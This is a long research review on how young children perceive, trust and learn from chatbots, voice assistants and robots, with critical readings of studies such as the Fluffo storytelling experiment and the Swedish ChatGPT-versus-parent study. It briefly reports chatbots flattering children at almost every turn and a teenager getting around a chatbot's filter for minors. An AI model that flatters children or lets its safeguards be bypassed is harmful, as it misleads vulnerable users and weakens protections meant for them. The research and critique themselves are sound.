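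It is also unclear how the children understood the questions. Fluffo is a character with a home and a favorite food, and a child who says that Fluffo can be sad may mean it in the way that Winnie-the-Pooh can be sad. The published questionnaire includes questions about what Fluffo can do but none about what Fluffo is. By the time of the interview, the children had also watched their parents chat with the panda, which may have encouraged them to take it seriously. For parents, the correct answer to almost every question is yes, so their scores can't be used to identify children who said yes to everything. A less humanlike AI would have been a helpful comparison, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have one.

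### Whether seeing a mind in Fluffo went with talking to it more

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not talk with it more and were not more likely to prefer it as a partner. If the published rates are turns per second, children exchanged remarks with a parent about seven times a minute and with Fluffo once or twice. *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent* (Chin, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group with eight child-parent pairs, also found shorter and more frequent exchanges with parents. The slower pace with Fluffo is probably due in part to the equipment, since every reply had to pass through speech recognition, GPT-4 and a researcher. Counting turns may also be a poor way to measure how absorbed a child is.

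Children still liked Fluffo. Of the 19 who named a favorite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven the one with Fluffo and a parent, and four the one with the parent alone. Praise may be part of the reason, since Chin and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave positive feedback more often than parents did. In *The Costs of Youth Attachment to AI Companions*, a February 2026 podcast interview from Children and Screens, Kim recalled that the chatbot complimented the child's idea at almost every turn and that the children's faces lit up. Novelty could also explain the result, since these children had all told stories with a parent before and hardly any had told one with a chatbot. A child could like Fluffo for either reason without believing that it has a mind.

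### Measuring brain activity with light

Young children have trouble describing their own thoughts, so Kim and colleagues also recorded brain activity. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which the child wears a cap fitted with small light sources and detectors. Near-infrared light passes through the scalp and skull, and blood absorbs it differently depending on the blood's oxygen level. Active areas of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood, so changes in the light reaching the detectors indirectly indicate activity near the brain's surface. The method tolerates some movement, which makes it practical for young children during storytelling.

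The main result was that children's beliefs were related to activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper middle of the forehead that tends to be active when people work out what someone else is thinking. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who said yes to more of the questions about perceiving showed more activity there (r = 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the parent joined in, children who said yes to more of the questions showed less activity (r = −0.66). With the parent alone, there was no relationship. In the podcast, Kim said that overall activity across the front of the brain did not differ drastically between Fluffo and the parent.

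Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear works harder to figure out what it is thinking. A parent who is present can explain a strange reply or correct a misunderstanding, which leaves the child with less to figure out. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The first correlation comes from 18 children and the second from 17. With 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The team also tested four kinds of belief against several brain areas. The result held after a correction for multiple tests, but they describe correcting for the brain areas and sessions and don't mention the kinds of belief.

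The two correlations also depend on each other. According to the preprint, the researchers measured activity in each session relative to the child's average over all three, so a child who is above her average in one session has to be below it in another. Belief in Fluffo's senses was unrelated to activity in the parent-only session. Since it was correlated with higher activity in the Fluffo session, it almost had to be correlated with lower activity in the joint session. The negative correlation therefore adds little information, and it can't show that activity in the joint session was low in absolute terms.

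Kim and colleagues also report that children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo rated themselves as more scared at the end of the visit (r = 0.59). They call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They mention the uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human things can be unsettling. But hardly any of the children were scared. The average, spread and range in the preprint for 22 children fit only one set of answers, in which 18 chose the lowest rating, three the next one up and one the highest. A single frightened child could produce much of a correlation like this, and the cap might have frightened that child rather than Fluffo.

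### Whether it helps to have a parent there

The brain results can't establish that a parent's company protects a child from any effects of being alone with a chatbot, mainly because the session with the parent and Fluffo always came last. By then the children had told two stories and knew how Fluffo behaved, so they had less to figure out regardless of who was in the room. They may also have been tired. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a follow-up study should vary the order. A group of children who met Fluffo alone a second time would also be a useful comparison.

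Less activity in this part of the brain is not clearly a benefit either. It could mean that the parent made Fluffo easier to understand, or equally that the parent did most of the thinking and the child did little. The researchers counted conversational turns but didn't analyze whether parents clarified what Fluffo meant, so it is unknown whether parents gave the help the researchers propose. They also asked about mental states and mood only once, at the end, so the study can't show whether a parent's presence led children to attribute fewer mental states to Fluffo or to feel calmer.

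The children's preferences are a more modest reason to include parents. When asked whom they would choose for another story, 10 of 20 children wanted both Fluffo and a parent, six wanted only Fluffo and three wanted only the parent. Most evidently didn't mind a parent taking part, which matters because co-use is unlikely to last if children resist it.

Other evidence on co-use is scarce. *Four- and five-year-old children's use of Doubao conversational artificial intelligence in kindergarten* (2026) is an interview study of a Chinese chatbot. Its main themes include how a physically present person helped children begin talking with the AI, and the paradox of a partner that seems both human and non-human. Interviews can show how a teacher eases children into a conversation, but not whether the children understand the chatbot better afterwards. Kim advises parents to try chatbots together with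 their children, but she was speaking of older children. In her example, she and her 15-year-old son compared the answers that a parent's account and a minor's account gave to risky questions, and he got around the filter on his own account. A parent of a five-year-old would learn less from that exercise and would have to do most of the explaining.

### Four design features that make a chatbot seem like someone

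The researchers chose Fluffo's name, face and friendliness. Hansinie Jayathilake and Renkai Ma of the University of Cincinnati reviewed 35 studies of children and LLM chatbots to find out which such choices lead children to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. Their review, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, came out in July 2026 and covers studies that appeared up to August 2025. They sorted the features into four groups, and Fluffo had features from each.

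| Design feature | Studies (of 35) | Examples from the review | Fluffo's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | 19 | A life story, an accent, saying "I" | A home in the mountains and a favorite food |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | Calling itself a friend, sympathy, jokes | Greeting children by name and praising their ideas |
| Help that adapts to the child | 14 | Harder or easier questions, encouragement after a silence | Open questions and retelling the child's story so far |
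| Non-human character | 10 | A friendly tree, an emu, a cartoon cat | An animated red panda |

Jayathilake and Ma link the first three groups to the three-factor theory, which explains anthropomorphism by people's knowledge of humans, their wish to predict and their wish for company. The theory fits personas and companionship well but adaptive help poorly. Jayathilake and Ma say adaptive help works by making the interaction less uncertain, but according to the theory, people treat a thing as human partly because they can't predict it. A chatbot that gives clear, well-timed help should therefore give a child less reason to treat it as human. Perhaps children see a mind in such a chatbot because its questions respond to what they have just said, which would agree with the reasons children gave Xu and Warschauer for believing that a voice assistant could think.

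In their review, Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough to prompt anthropomorphism, whatever the chatbot looks like, because children treated even trees and emus as social partners. If they are right, giving a chatbot a robot face or a plain screen would do little to reduce anthropomorphism while it still chatted like a friend. But a cartoon emu is a poor test of this claim, because children's books are full of animals who talk and have feelings, which invites a child to treat the emu as a character in a story. Alexa is a better test because it has no face. Flanagan's comparison of Alexa with Nao suggests that conversation may be enough for a child to believe that a machine thinks, while a body makes it easier to believe that it can be hurt.

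Each number in the table counts studies in which the researchers reported that a feature prompted children to respond to the chatbot as if it were human. The counts don't show how strong the effect was, or whether it would disappear without the feature. Most of the chatbots combined several features, as Fluffo did. To learn what each feature contributes, researchers would have to give some children a Fluffo that never praises, for example, and others one without a face. Rules against human-like design, such as England's standards for AI products in schools, would have firmer support if such experiments existed for young children.

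The closest study involves children of middle-school age. In the podcast, Kim described how they and their parents saw two versions of a chatbot's conversation with a child of about the same age. In one, the chatbot called itself a friend and said it was there for the user. In the other, it was kind but made clear that it was an AI without real emotions. About two-thirds of the children preferred the friend and rated it higher for trust, likability and closeness, but they did not find it significantly more helpful. Those who reported more stress and anxiety or poorer family relationships were more likely to choose it, as the theory would predict for children who want company. For these older children, a chatbot could apparently stop calling itself a friend without becoming less useful. Five-year-olds might react differently, since they may not understand what it means for a speaker to have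 no real emotions.

### Friend and machine at once

In 20 of the 35 studies, children gave the chatbot a social role, usually friend, teacher or playmate and occasionally a kind of parent. In twelve, they explained its failures as they would a person's, saying that a chatbot that fell silent was tired, hungry or even dead. In ten, they tested the relationship by asking personal questions or telling secrets. Another group of twelve studies found mixed behavior toward the chatbot, with many children saying please and thank you and some teenagers insulting or manipulating it on purpose. In seven of these studies, children saw the AI as better than themselves at something, and one participant in a study of nine- to fourteen-year-olds felt "like an idiot" compared with it.

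The most important of the five outcomes for early schooling is probably what Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness, which they found in eight studies. For example, a child says that people programmed the chatbot, then asks it whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma describe this both as holding two contradictory understandings, one intellectual and one emotional, and as willingly going along with an illusion. These are different, because a child who goes along with an illusion is playing and knows that the chatbot isn't happy. In two of the studies, children believed that people had made the chatbot but that it could think for itself. That belief isn't contradictory, since many adults hold it too. Kim said in the podcast that children's understanding lies somewhere between machine and human, which is closer to the in-between category that Kahn proposed. A researcher could separate these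 possibilities by asking the child plainly, after the game is over, whether the chatbot had really been happy.

Jayathilake and Ma call this double view the most protective of the five outcomes and say that it is largely absent in the youngest children, roughly those under seven. Both claims go further than the evidence, though together they would be worrying if true, because the children most inclined to see a mind in a machine would be the least able to remember that it is a machine. The review doesn't show that children with a double view trust a chatbot less or tell it less. Its own table also lists the youngest group under two of the four forms of the double view: comparing chatbots with other technology, and thinking of them as made by people yet able to act by themselves. The youngest didn't understand the chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI or contrast its way of working with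 human creativity, but few adults would expect a five-year-old to do either.

The review's finding that children told chatbots secrets only from about age seven upward is also weak. Only eight of the 35 studies belong to the youngest group, and the AI in those eight supported story reading, helped invent tales, or answered questions about science, nature and schoolwork. None of it was meant to get children talking about their feelings, as several of the chatbots for older children were. The finding therefore doesn't show that a five-year-old wouldn't confide in a chatbot that asked about her day.

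Only one of the eight studies was limited to children under six. In it, Australian three- to five-year-olds talked with a tree. Most of the 35 studies lasted a single session or a few short ones, and 28 used OpenAI's GPT models. The longer studies included a two-week one in the homes of six- to ten-year-olds and a five-week one whose participants averaged fourteen years old. A single session shows how children respond to a chatbot when it is new to them. It can't show whether a child who asks a tree if it is tired will, a month later, have lost interest in it or started to worry about it.

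## ChatGPT or a parent: whom children ask, and whose answers they adopt

A child may enjoy telling stories with Fluffo but still take her serious questions to her mother. Psychologists use the term "selective trust" for a child's choice of whom to ask and whom to believe. In a typical experiment, the child picks which of two sources to ask, then hears an answer from each and says which one she accepts. The two choices can differ. For example, a child might ask a smart speaker for fun but believe the adult.

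Earlier experiments mostly compared scripted machines with adults the child didn't know. Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck instead had children choose between ChatGPT and their own mother or father. They published the study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

### A phone, an iPad and 21 questions

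The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in Sweden during 2025. Each child first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes. It spoke through an iPad in a lively voice, and the researchers had given it the child's name and interests. The child's parent waited in a nearby room, and the child could reach them by smartphone. The child then had to choose whether the AI or the parent would answer each of 21 questions. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that parents wouldn't know when their child had chosen the AI.

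Seven of the questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word had been. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means when somebody keeps looking at you and says nothing. Scores for each set run from −7 (the child always chose the parent) to +7 (the child always chose the AI). Adding 7 to the score and dividing by 2 gives the number of questions that went to the AI, so a score of 2.74 means about 4.9 questions out of 7.

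| Kind of question | Score at age 6 | AI chosen (of 7) | Score at age 8 | AI chosen (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 | 4.6 | 2.09 | 4.5 |
| About other people | 2.74 | 4.9 | 2.83 | 4.9 |
| Personal | −2.60 | 2.2 | −4.26 | 1.4 |

An even split would be 3.5 of the seven questions, so children leaned toward ChatGPT both for facts and for questions about other people, though they still chose parents for two or more of every seven. The small difference between those two kinds of question was not statistically significant. Astor and colleagues had predicted that children would prefer the AI for facts and the parent for personal questions. They made no prediction for questions about other people, since children might think that humans understand feelings best, or might assume that such questions have a correct answer they could look up.

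The personal questions also give a rough idea of how much novelty mattered. ChatGPT could not have known a child's first word, yet the six-year-olds directed about two of the seven personal questions to it. Some of them may have believed it knew, but some probably just wanted to hear the iPad talk. The same curiosity would have raised ChatGPT's score on the other questions. It can't explain why children's preference changed with the kind of question, so that change is a more reliable finding than the overall preference for ChatGPT.

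When the researchers asked who knows the most about things, 51 percent of the children said the AI, 23 percent said their parents and 26 percent said both knew equally much. Only one eight-year-old chose the parent, so about 15 of the 35 six-year-olds did. But 82 percent of the children said the AI could make mistakes. The figure was 94 percent among eight-year-olds, so it must have been around 70 percent among six-year-olds.

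Astor and colleagues call this a "developmental paradox" because the older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents while being more aware that it could be wrong. The paradox appears mainly in what the children said. In their choices, eight-year-olds turned to ChatGPT about as often as six-year-olds did for facts and for questions about people, and less often for personal questions. As in the Morning Consult poll of parents, awareness that AI makes mistakes can coexist with reliance on it. One six-year-old said that everyone can make mistakes. Another answered, "Yes, he just lied," which differs from a mistake because only someone who could have told the truth can lie. By Baier's standard, that child was treating ChatGPT as something that could betray her trust.

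The researchers acknowledge that they tested one AI system in one Swedish university city, with a fairly uniform group of families. They tested the two age groups in separate waves, so differences between the ages could partly reflect when each group took part. The children also had more time to get used to the AI than to talking with their parent over the phone, and ChatGPT may have attracted them because it was new. The researchers did not ask the children to explain their choices. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that studies typically measure trust with surveys or either-or judgments, which capture little of the child's reasoning.

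### Sorting sources or handing over questions about people

The children may have chosen their sources sensibly. One child in the study said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." If the other questions about people were like the one about staring, they named nobody, so a parent's knowledge of the child's classmates was of little use. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can suggest several plausible reasons why someone might stare. A child who picks ChatGPT for one afternoon also loses little, because she can ask her mother the same question later.

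The other reading is more worrying. Why a particular person is staring depends on who they are and what happened between them and the child, and a parent who doesn't know can ask. ChatGPT could not, because the researchers had instructed it not to ask follow-up questions. Astor and colleagues point out that questions like this have no single verifiable answer. Drawing on the psychologist Susan Carey, they also argue that children develop new concepts partly through the language available to them. A child who often asks a chatbot about people may therefore adopt its way of describing motives and feelings, perhaps including her own. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing*, a theoretical preprint, similarly argues that conversational AI will change how children interpret social situations, because it replies without lived experience or a personal stake.

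The first reading fits the personal questions well. But the children showed no sign of seeing questions about other people as special, since they treated them much like questions about the moon. Other research also suggests that children sort questions only coarsely. Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age seven, children often prefer technology to people for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. A device can look up the first two, but not the future. The effect on children's concepts remains a prediction, since Astor and colleagues measured which source the children chose, not what they did with the answers.

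Somewhat older children seem to care what sort of mind a machine has. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed American children aged six to nine pictures of Nao robots that differed only in color. The experimenter said that one robot could understand and remember things, another could feel happy, sad or loving, and a third could get hungry or tired. The paper reports three studies with 287 participants in total. In the last study, children trusted the thinking robot over the feeling one when they needed a fact, but not when they had to choose which robot to imitate in a social situation.

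However, children began to judge the robots differently only at about age seven or eight. In the first study, the children as a whole were about as keen to learn from the feeling robot as from the thinking one (2.07 and 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 3). A six-year-old may not yet have a firm idea of what a machine would need to explain people. The robots were also hypothetical, and the experimenter told the children exactly what each could do, whereas a child talking to ChatGPT has to work this out for herself.

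### Alexa against a classmate or a teacher

Children divided their questions between machines and people in a similar way before ChatGPT existed. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) had 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight choose between asking a voice assistant and asking a person. The older children were more likely to ask the assistant factual questions and the person personal ones. In another study in the paper, children heard statements from both, and which source they believed predicted what they later remembered. So whom a child believes can affect what she learns, even if the experimenter never tells her who was right.

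In the largest recent comparison, *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 310 American children aged four to six over Zoom. In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you." In the second, 167 others chose between the assistant and a teacher from their school. For each of five science topics, such as why it rains, the children said whom they would ask. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each source and asked which one they liked.

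One of the two explanations was always circular, meaning it only restated the question. For example, when asked how fish breathe underwater, one source said that they take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it, while the other said that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. The assistant gave the good explanations to half of the children, and the human gave them to the other half.

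In both experiments, most children preferred to ask the assistant, and they sided with its explanations more often than with the person's. When the alternative was a classmate, the assistant's advantage hardly depended on the quality of its explanations, and children tended to call them good even when they were circular. Quality mattered more when the alternative was a teacher. Children sided with the teacher more often when the teacher gave the good explanations, and they were then evenly divided over whether the teacher or the assistant was better at answering science questions.

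Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. The first experiment supports this better than the second, in which children endorsed the assistant more often when it gave the good explanations. Children may instead have trusted the assistant more from the start, so that bad explanations did less to reduce their trust. Its voice can't have been the reason they trusted it more, because the experimenter read everything aloud.

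Some of that reputation may come from the study's design. Each child judged whichever of Alexa, Siri and Google she knew best, while the classmate and the teacher were just pictures, an imbalance that Haber and colleagues acknowledge. Their question about the explanations is also a weak measure of belief, since a child can like an answer without thinking it is true. Astor and colleagues avoided the imbalance in familiarity by using the child's own parent, and children still preferred the machine for facts.

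The effect of age is less clear. Six-year-olds in the second experiment leaned more toward the teacher than four-year-olds did, while Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found that children turned to the machine more for facts as they got older. School experience may explain the age difference in the second experiment. Most American four-year-olds have not started kindergarten, so "a teacher who teaches in your school" may mean little to them, whereas a six-year-old has a real person in mind. If so, some of the youngest children's apparent trust in machines may come from being unfamiliar with teachers.

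In a smaller experiment, reported in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) had 30 children aged five and six choose between an Amazon Echo speaker and a person for learning about obscure animals. The children more often wanted to ask the Echo, but when both gave them information, they did not reliably believe the Echo over the person. With only 30 children, the study could have missed a modest preference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the Swedish children would have believed ChatGPT if their mother had disagreed. Astor and colleagues did not test this, because each child heard only the source she had picked.

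### When the machine makes mistakes

Researchers who test whether children notice a machine's errors usually make the errors obvious. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a study by Stower and colleagues (2024) in which 111 children watched videos of a person and a robot naming familiar objects. In some conditions, one always named the objects correctly and the other always named them incorrectly. The children then saw unfamiliar objects and chose whom to ask for the name and whose answer to accept.

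Experiments disagree on whether preschoolers trust robots or humans more. Stower's main finding was that young children favored robots. Researchers in Singapore found the reverse among the younger children in a group aged three to five, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. When a robot and a person had both been wrong before, these children were more willing to accept new information from the person. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) tested robots that did not speak in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person, while five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot. So by the time they start school, children may care more about whether a source has been accurate than whether it is human.

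Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, followed trust from one answer to the next. They had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play an online game with either a Nao robot or a young woman called Anne, both on prerecorded video. In each of eight rounds:

1. The player saw a strange object with three possible made-up names.
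2. The partner said which name it thought was correct.
3. The player chose a name, and trust meant choosing the one the partner had suggested.
4. The game showed at once whether each of them was right.

Each partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, some partners said "oops I made a mistake." Others added that they were very sorry. A third group pointed a finger and gloated that they had given the wrong name on purpose.

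The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children and the adults did, and they became more skeptical after errors. Trust fell fastest when the partner had misled the player on purpose. Children, especially the older ones, then refused the partner's help outright, but adults did not. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the goals of learning change when formal schooling begins. A first-grader who has to learn to read may care more about getting a word right than a four-year-old who is playing does.

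Older children went on trusting the robot for longer when it apologized, but an apology from the woman had no such effect. Flanagan and colleagues had thought that signals like this might keep learners from giving up on a technology after one glitch. In their game, though, the partner that apologized was no more accurate afterwards, so a child who kept following it kept getting the answer wrong. The finding should also make chatbot designers cautious, because a program can apologize without becoming more reliable. The groups were small, with 28 children for each combination of partner and reaction.

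The players in Flanagan's game learned after every round whether the robot had been right, which may explain the apparent conflict with the preference for machines in the Swedish study. A six-year-old who asks ChatGPT how far away the moon is gets no such feedback, and a wrong answer will probably sound as confident as a correct one. Being able to drop a bad source is of little use to her if she can't tell that it is bad. It helps even less with questions about people, such as why the other child was staring, because she may never find out the real answer.

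Children might also learn to judge a machine by how it works, not only by how accurate it has been. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* cites work by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which children's trust in conversational agents shifted most when they learned where the agents got their information. A teacher could explain where Alexa gets its information even to children who have never noticed it make a mistake.

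### Three robots and an obviously wrong answer

In all of these experiments, children didn't know the answer and needed a source. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied what adults do when they can see the answer but other people contradict it. Participants had to say which of several lines was as long as another, an easy task, after everyone else in the group had named the same wrong line. Many went along with the group at least some of the time. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the procedure with robots (*Children conform, adults resist*, 2018).

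Gizmodo's *Robot Peer Pressure Is the Newest Tech Threat* reports that the researchers first tested 60 adults. Some judged the lines alone, some sat with three other people, and some sat with three Nao robots. In two of every three tests, the three people or robots all gave the same wrong answer. The adults yielded to the other people but not to the robots.

Children aged seven to nine then did the task alone or with the robots. The University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* reports that these children did conform. They answered 87 percent of the tests correctly when alone and 75 percent when with the robots. Of the wrong answers they gave with the robots, 74 percent matched the robots' answers.

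The robots influenced some answers, but most were still correct even when all three robots gave the wrong one. If the figures all cover the same tests, children with the robots made about 25 errors in every 100 answers, and 18 or 19 of those repeated the robots' error. Children working alone made 13 errors in 100, so the robots seem to have added about 12. The 74 percent match is less striking than it sounds because Asch's version had three lines to choose from, two of them wrong, so a child who simply misjudged the lengths would have agreed with the robots about half the time.

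Vollmer and colleagues describe the effect as normative conformity, which means going along with a group to fit in or avoid standing out. A child may also follow a group because she thinks it knows better, which psychologists call informational influence. The accuracy scores alone can't distinguish the two. A seven-year-old could have kept quiet about what she saw because she was embarrassed, or she could have decided that robots measure better than people do. The second explanation would fit machines' reputation for knowledge in the voice assistant studies. A researcher could test which explanation is right by letting some children answer in private, where there is no reason to fit in.

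The adults' results don't show that children are especially suggestible toward robots. Children may yield more to everybody, and the published comparison for children was between being alone and being with robots, with no group of other children. Unlike ChatGPT, the robots also had bodies, and there were three of them, all agreeing with one another. Asch found that adults hardly yielded to a single opponent but yielded far more to three. A lone voice from a speaker might therefore exert much less pressure, unless the child thinks it knows more than she does.

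Later experiments have changed some of these conditions. Flanagan and colleagues used a single robot on video, told players after each round who was right, and found that the older children quickly became skeptical. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi varied the kind of mind a robot had. Astor and colleagues replaced the robots with ChatGPT and the strangers with parents, but they tested whom children would consult, not whether they would change their answers under pressure. None of the three studies had a chatbot contradict a child who knew the answer. Such a test would be easy to run with a language model. Asking the child again the next day, with the machine out of the room, would show whether she had come to believe the chatbot's answer or had only gone along with it.

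## Reading a story with a machine: how children talk to it, what they learn, and whether habits carry over to people

In shared storybook reading, a machine can ask children questions, whereas in most of the experiments on trust the children ask the machine. Teachers call this way of reading dialogic reading. The reader pauses, asks what has happened or what might come next, and responds to the child's answer. Children understand stories better when adults read this way, but many parents lack the time or don't think of it, so researchers have built machines to do it. Researchers can also compare a person and a machine fairly, because both can ask the same questions about the same book.

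In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six from American childcare programs to one of three readings of a picture book about three bears in a boat. A Google Home Mini read the book to 33 children and stopped nine times to ask a question. An experimenter read it to 31 others with the same questions, and to the remaining 26 with no questions. All the children had the printed book in front of them.

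The speaker did not use a large language model. After each question it went through three steps:

1. Software turned the child's speech into text.
2. It sorted the text into one of four kinds: a correct answer, a wrong answer, an admission of not knowing, or anything else, including silence.
3. The speaker played a response that the researchers had written for that kind of answer, in a woman's recorded voice.

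The researchers first tested the speaker with 20 children and expanded the list of answers. When the speaker asked what the weather would do, many children said it was scary, so the researchers added "scary" to the list. A reading tutor like this can say only what its designers wrote, which is relevant to whether school bans on generative AI should cover reading tutors.

| Measure | Adult, no questions | Adult, with questions | Speaker, with questions |
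|---|---|---|---|
| Story comprehension (0–22) | 9.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Words per reply, easier questions | – | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Words per reply, harder questions | – | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Relevance of replies (0–2) | – | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Correct replies | – | 52% | 51% |
| Clarity of speech (0–2) | – | 1.87 | 1.93 |

When the story had stated the answer to a question, such as what the bears broke, children said about as much to the speaker as to the adult. When they had to infer something or sum up events, their replies to the adult were about two words longer. Children spoke slightly more clearly to the speaker, though almost every reply was easy to understand with either partner.

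Xu and colleagues don't report separately how often children replied. Silence counted as zero words and zero relevance, so the lower averages for children talking to the speaker could come from more silences, shorter replies or both. Silence also counted as a wrong answer, yet both groups answered correctly about equally often. Children who knew the answer apparently gave it whether the adult or the speaker asked. Those who didn't know may have offered the adult a guess about the story, but stayed silent or gone off the subject with the speaker. This would fit the researchers' suggestion that a person's presence encourages children to keep a conversation going.

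Children may engage more with a machine that responds to what they say. In an experiment that Xu and others published in 2024, children at first answered such a machine about as often as one that gave the same sort of feedback regardless, but they engaged more with the responsive one as the session went on. A language model can respond to almost anything, but Chin and colleagues found that children had less frequent exchanges with ChatGPT than with parents.

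### What children learn from an AI reading partner

Both groups that answered questions understood the bear story better than the group that only listened, and the two had almost identical average scores. The speaker may still have been less effective than the adult, because its group happened to have somewhat larger vocabularies. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the adult's group scored higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. With about 30 children in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as half a standard deviation, or roughly three points out of 22. The adult also had to keep to a script, whereas a parent might have reminded the child of their own trip on a boat.

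Later trials have supported the main result. Xu's group assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a machine, with or without questions. The machine's questions helped comprehension much as an adult's did, and children made more remarks about the story and fewer about other things. Since some children heard the machine only read aloud, the novelty of a talking speaker is unlikely to explain the gain. *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* describes a trial of the same design with 148 children in Beijing, nearly six years old on average, from families with fewer resources. The chatbot again supported comprehension and word learning about as well as a person did.

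As that title indicates, the Beijing children with stronger language skills gained more in comprehension. This is discouraging if the hope is that reading machines will help the children who are furthest behind. But in a 2026 primary school trial that compared a chatbot with trainee teachers, the chatbot helped weaker and less motivated readers most. The two results may be compatible, because a kindergartner needs good spoken language to follow a chatbot's questions, while a primary pupil who reads poorly may speak well.

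Perhaps the most favorable result for AI comes from a randomized trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Some read an interactive e-book with a language model that asked questions and gave hints, while the others read with a parent. The AI group did better in comprehension and about as well in vocabulary and retelling the story, both immediately and on a delayed test. Parents who aren't fluent in English would be at a disadvantage here, so the result may not extend to stories in the family's own language. However, families with such parents are also the ones who would find a machine that reads English most useful.

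In a trial published in October 2026, children who read with both a parent and a robot made the largest gains in mathematical language, meaning words for amounts, comparisons and the like, and also improved in numeracy. The gains were still present at a later test. Children who read with the robot alone improved less in mathematical language and did not improve in numeracy.

There is less evidence about regular use at home. *AI vs. Parent*, a poster presented in April 2026, followed ten children through 150 home literacy sessions over six weeks. An AI tutor and the parents followed the planned instruction about equally closely, but ten children are too few to show much about learning.

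In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Ying Xu argues that children develop mainly through the parts of a conversation they drive themselves, and that AI still does too little to encourage these. Xu does not conclude from such results that machines can replace human readers. The shorter replies to harder questions are consistent with Xu's argument, because those questions gave children the most room to elaborate. If children lose anything by saying less, it is probably practice in talking, and a comprehension test after one story wouldn't detect that loss.

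### Mishearings and how children deal with them

When one speaker misunderstands another, somebody has to notice and correct it, which researchers call repair. A child might repeat a word, say "I didn't say that," or ask what the other person meant. This is useful practice because she has to work out what her listener got wrong.

In research published in 2022, voice assistants responded appropriately to what children said only about half the time. Thomas and colleagues (2023) found that speech recognition worked worst for bilingual children who were stronger in their home language, so these children probably face more misunderstandings than others.

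*I Said Knight, Not Night!* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared how children repair breakdowns in conversation with a machine and with a person. Seventy-one children aged four to eight made up stories for about twenty minutes, 32 of them with GPT-4 speaking through a smart speaker and 39 with an experimenter sitting beside them. The conversations with GPT-4 broke down 105 times and those with the experimenter 74 times. Children tried to repair 43 percent of the breakdowns with GPT-4 and 78 percent of those with the experimenter.

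The children also used different kinds of repair, mostly repeating themselves with the person but asking for clarification in more than half of their repairs with GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's questions would have confused anyone. It asked one child how the characters would "estimate the time state by subtracting the obstacle of the bear's territory."

Sometimes children went along with the machine's mistake. When one child said "perhaps," GPT-4 took it for "a hat" and asked what color the hat was. The child smiled awkwardly and said, "Yellow." No child did this with the experimenter. Li and colleagues count it as a form of repair, although it leaves the misunderstanding in place. By their percentages, it happened in nine of the 105 breakdowns, while in 60 the children made no repair.

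A child who follows the machine's lead isn't always submitting to it. When GPT-4 misheard another child's name as Plankton, the child noticed the mistake and apparently liked it. The child laughed, told the researcher "He said Plankton," and carried on with Plankton as the thief in the story.

Children may have repaired misunderstandings less with GPT-4 because of how it behaved rather than what they thought it was. In the published examples, the experimenter looked confused or repeated the odd word as a question, which invites a child to explain. GPT-4 built the wrong word into the story and asked about it, so a child had to correct it without being invited to.

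Gampe and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by staging the errors. Children aged five and six played a remote treasure-hunt game with a partner called Sila, whom the researchers introduced to some as a human and to others as a voice assistant. Sila deliberately misunderstood both groups. After an error, children who thought Sila was a machine were less likely to keep the conversation going. They also made fewer remarks of the kind that show speakers have understood each other. Since both groups faced planned errors, the result suggests that what children believe about their partner affects how hard they try to communicate.

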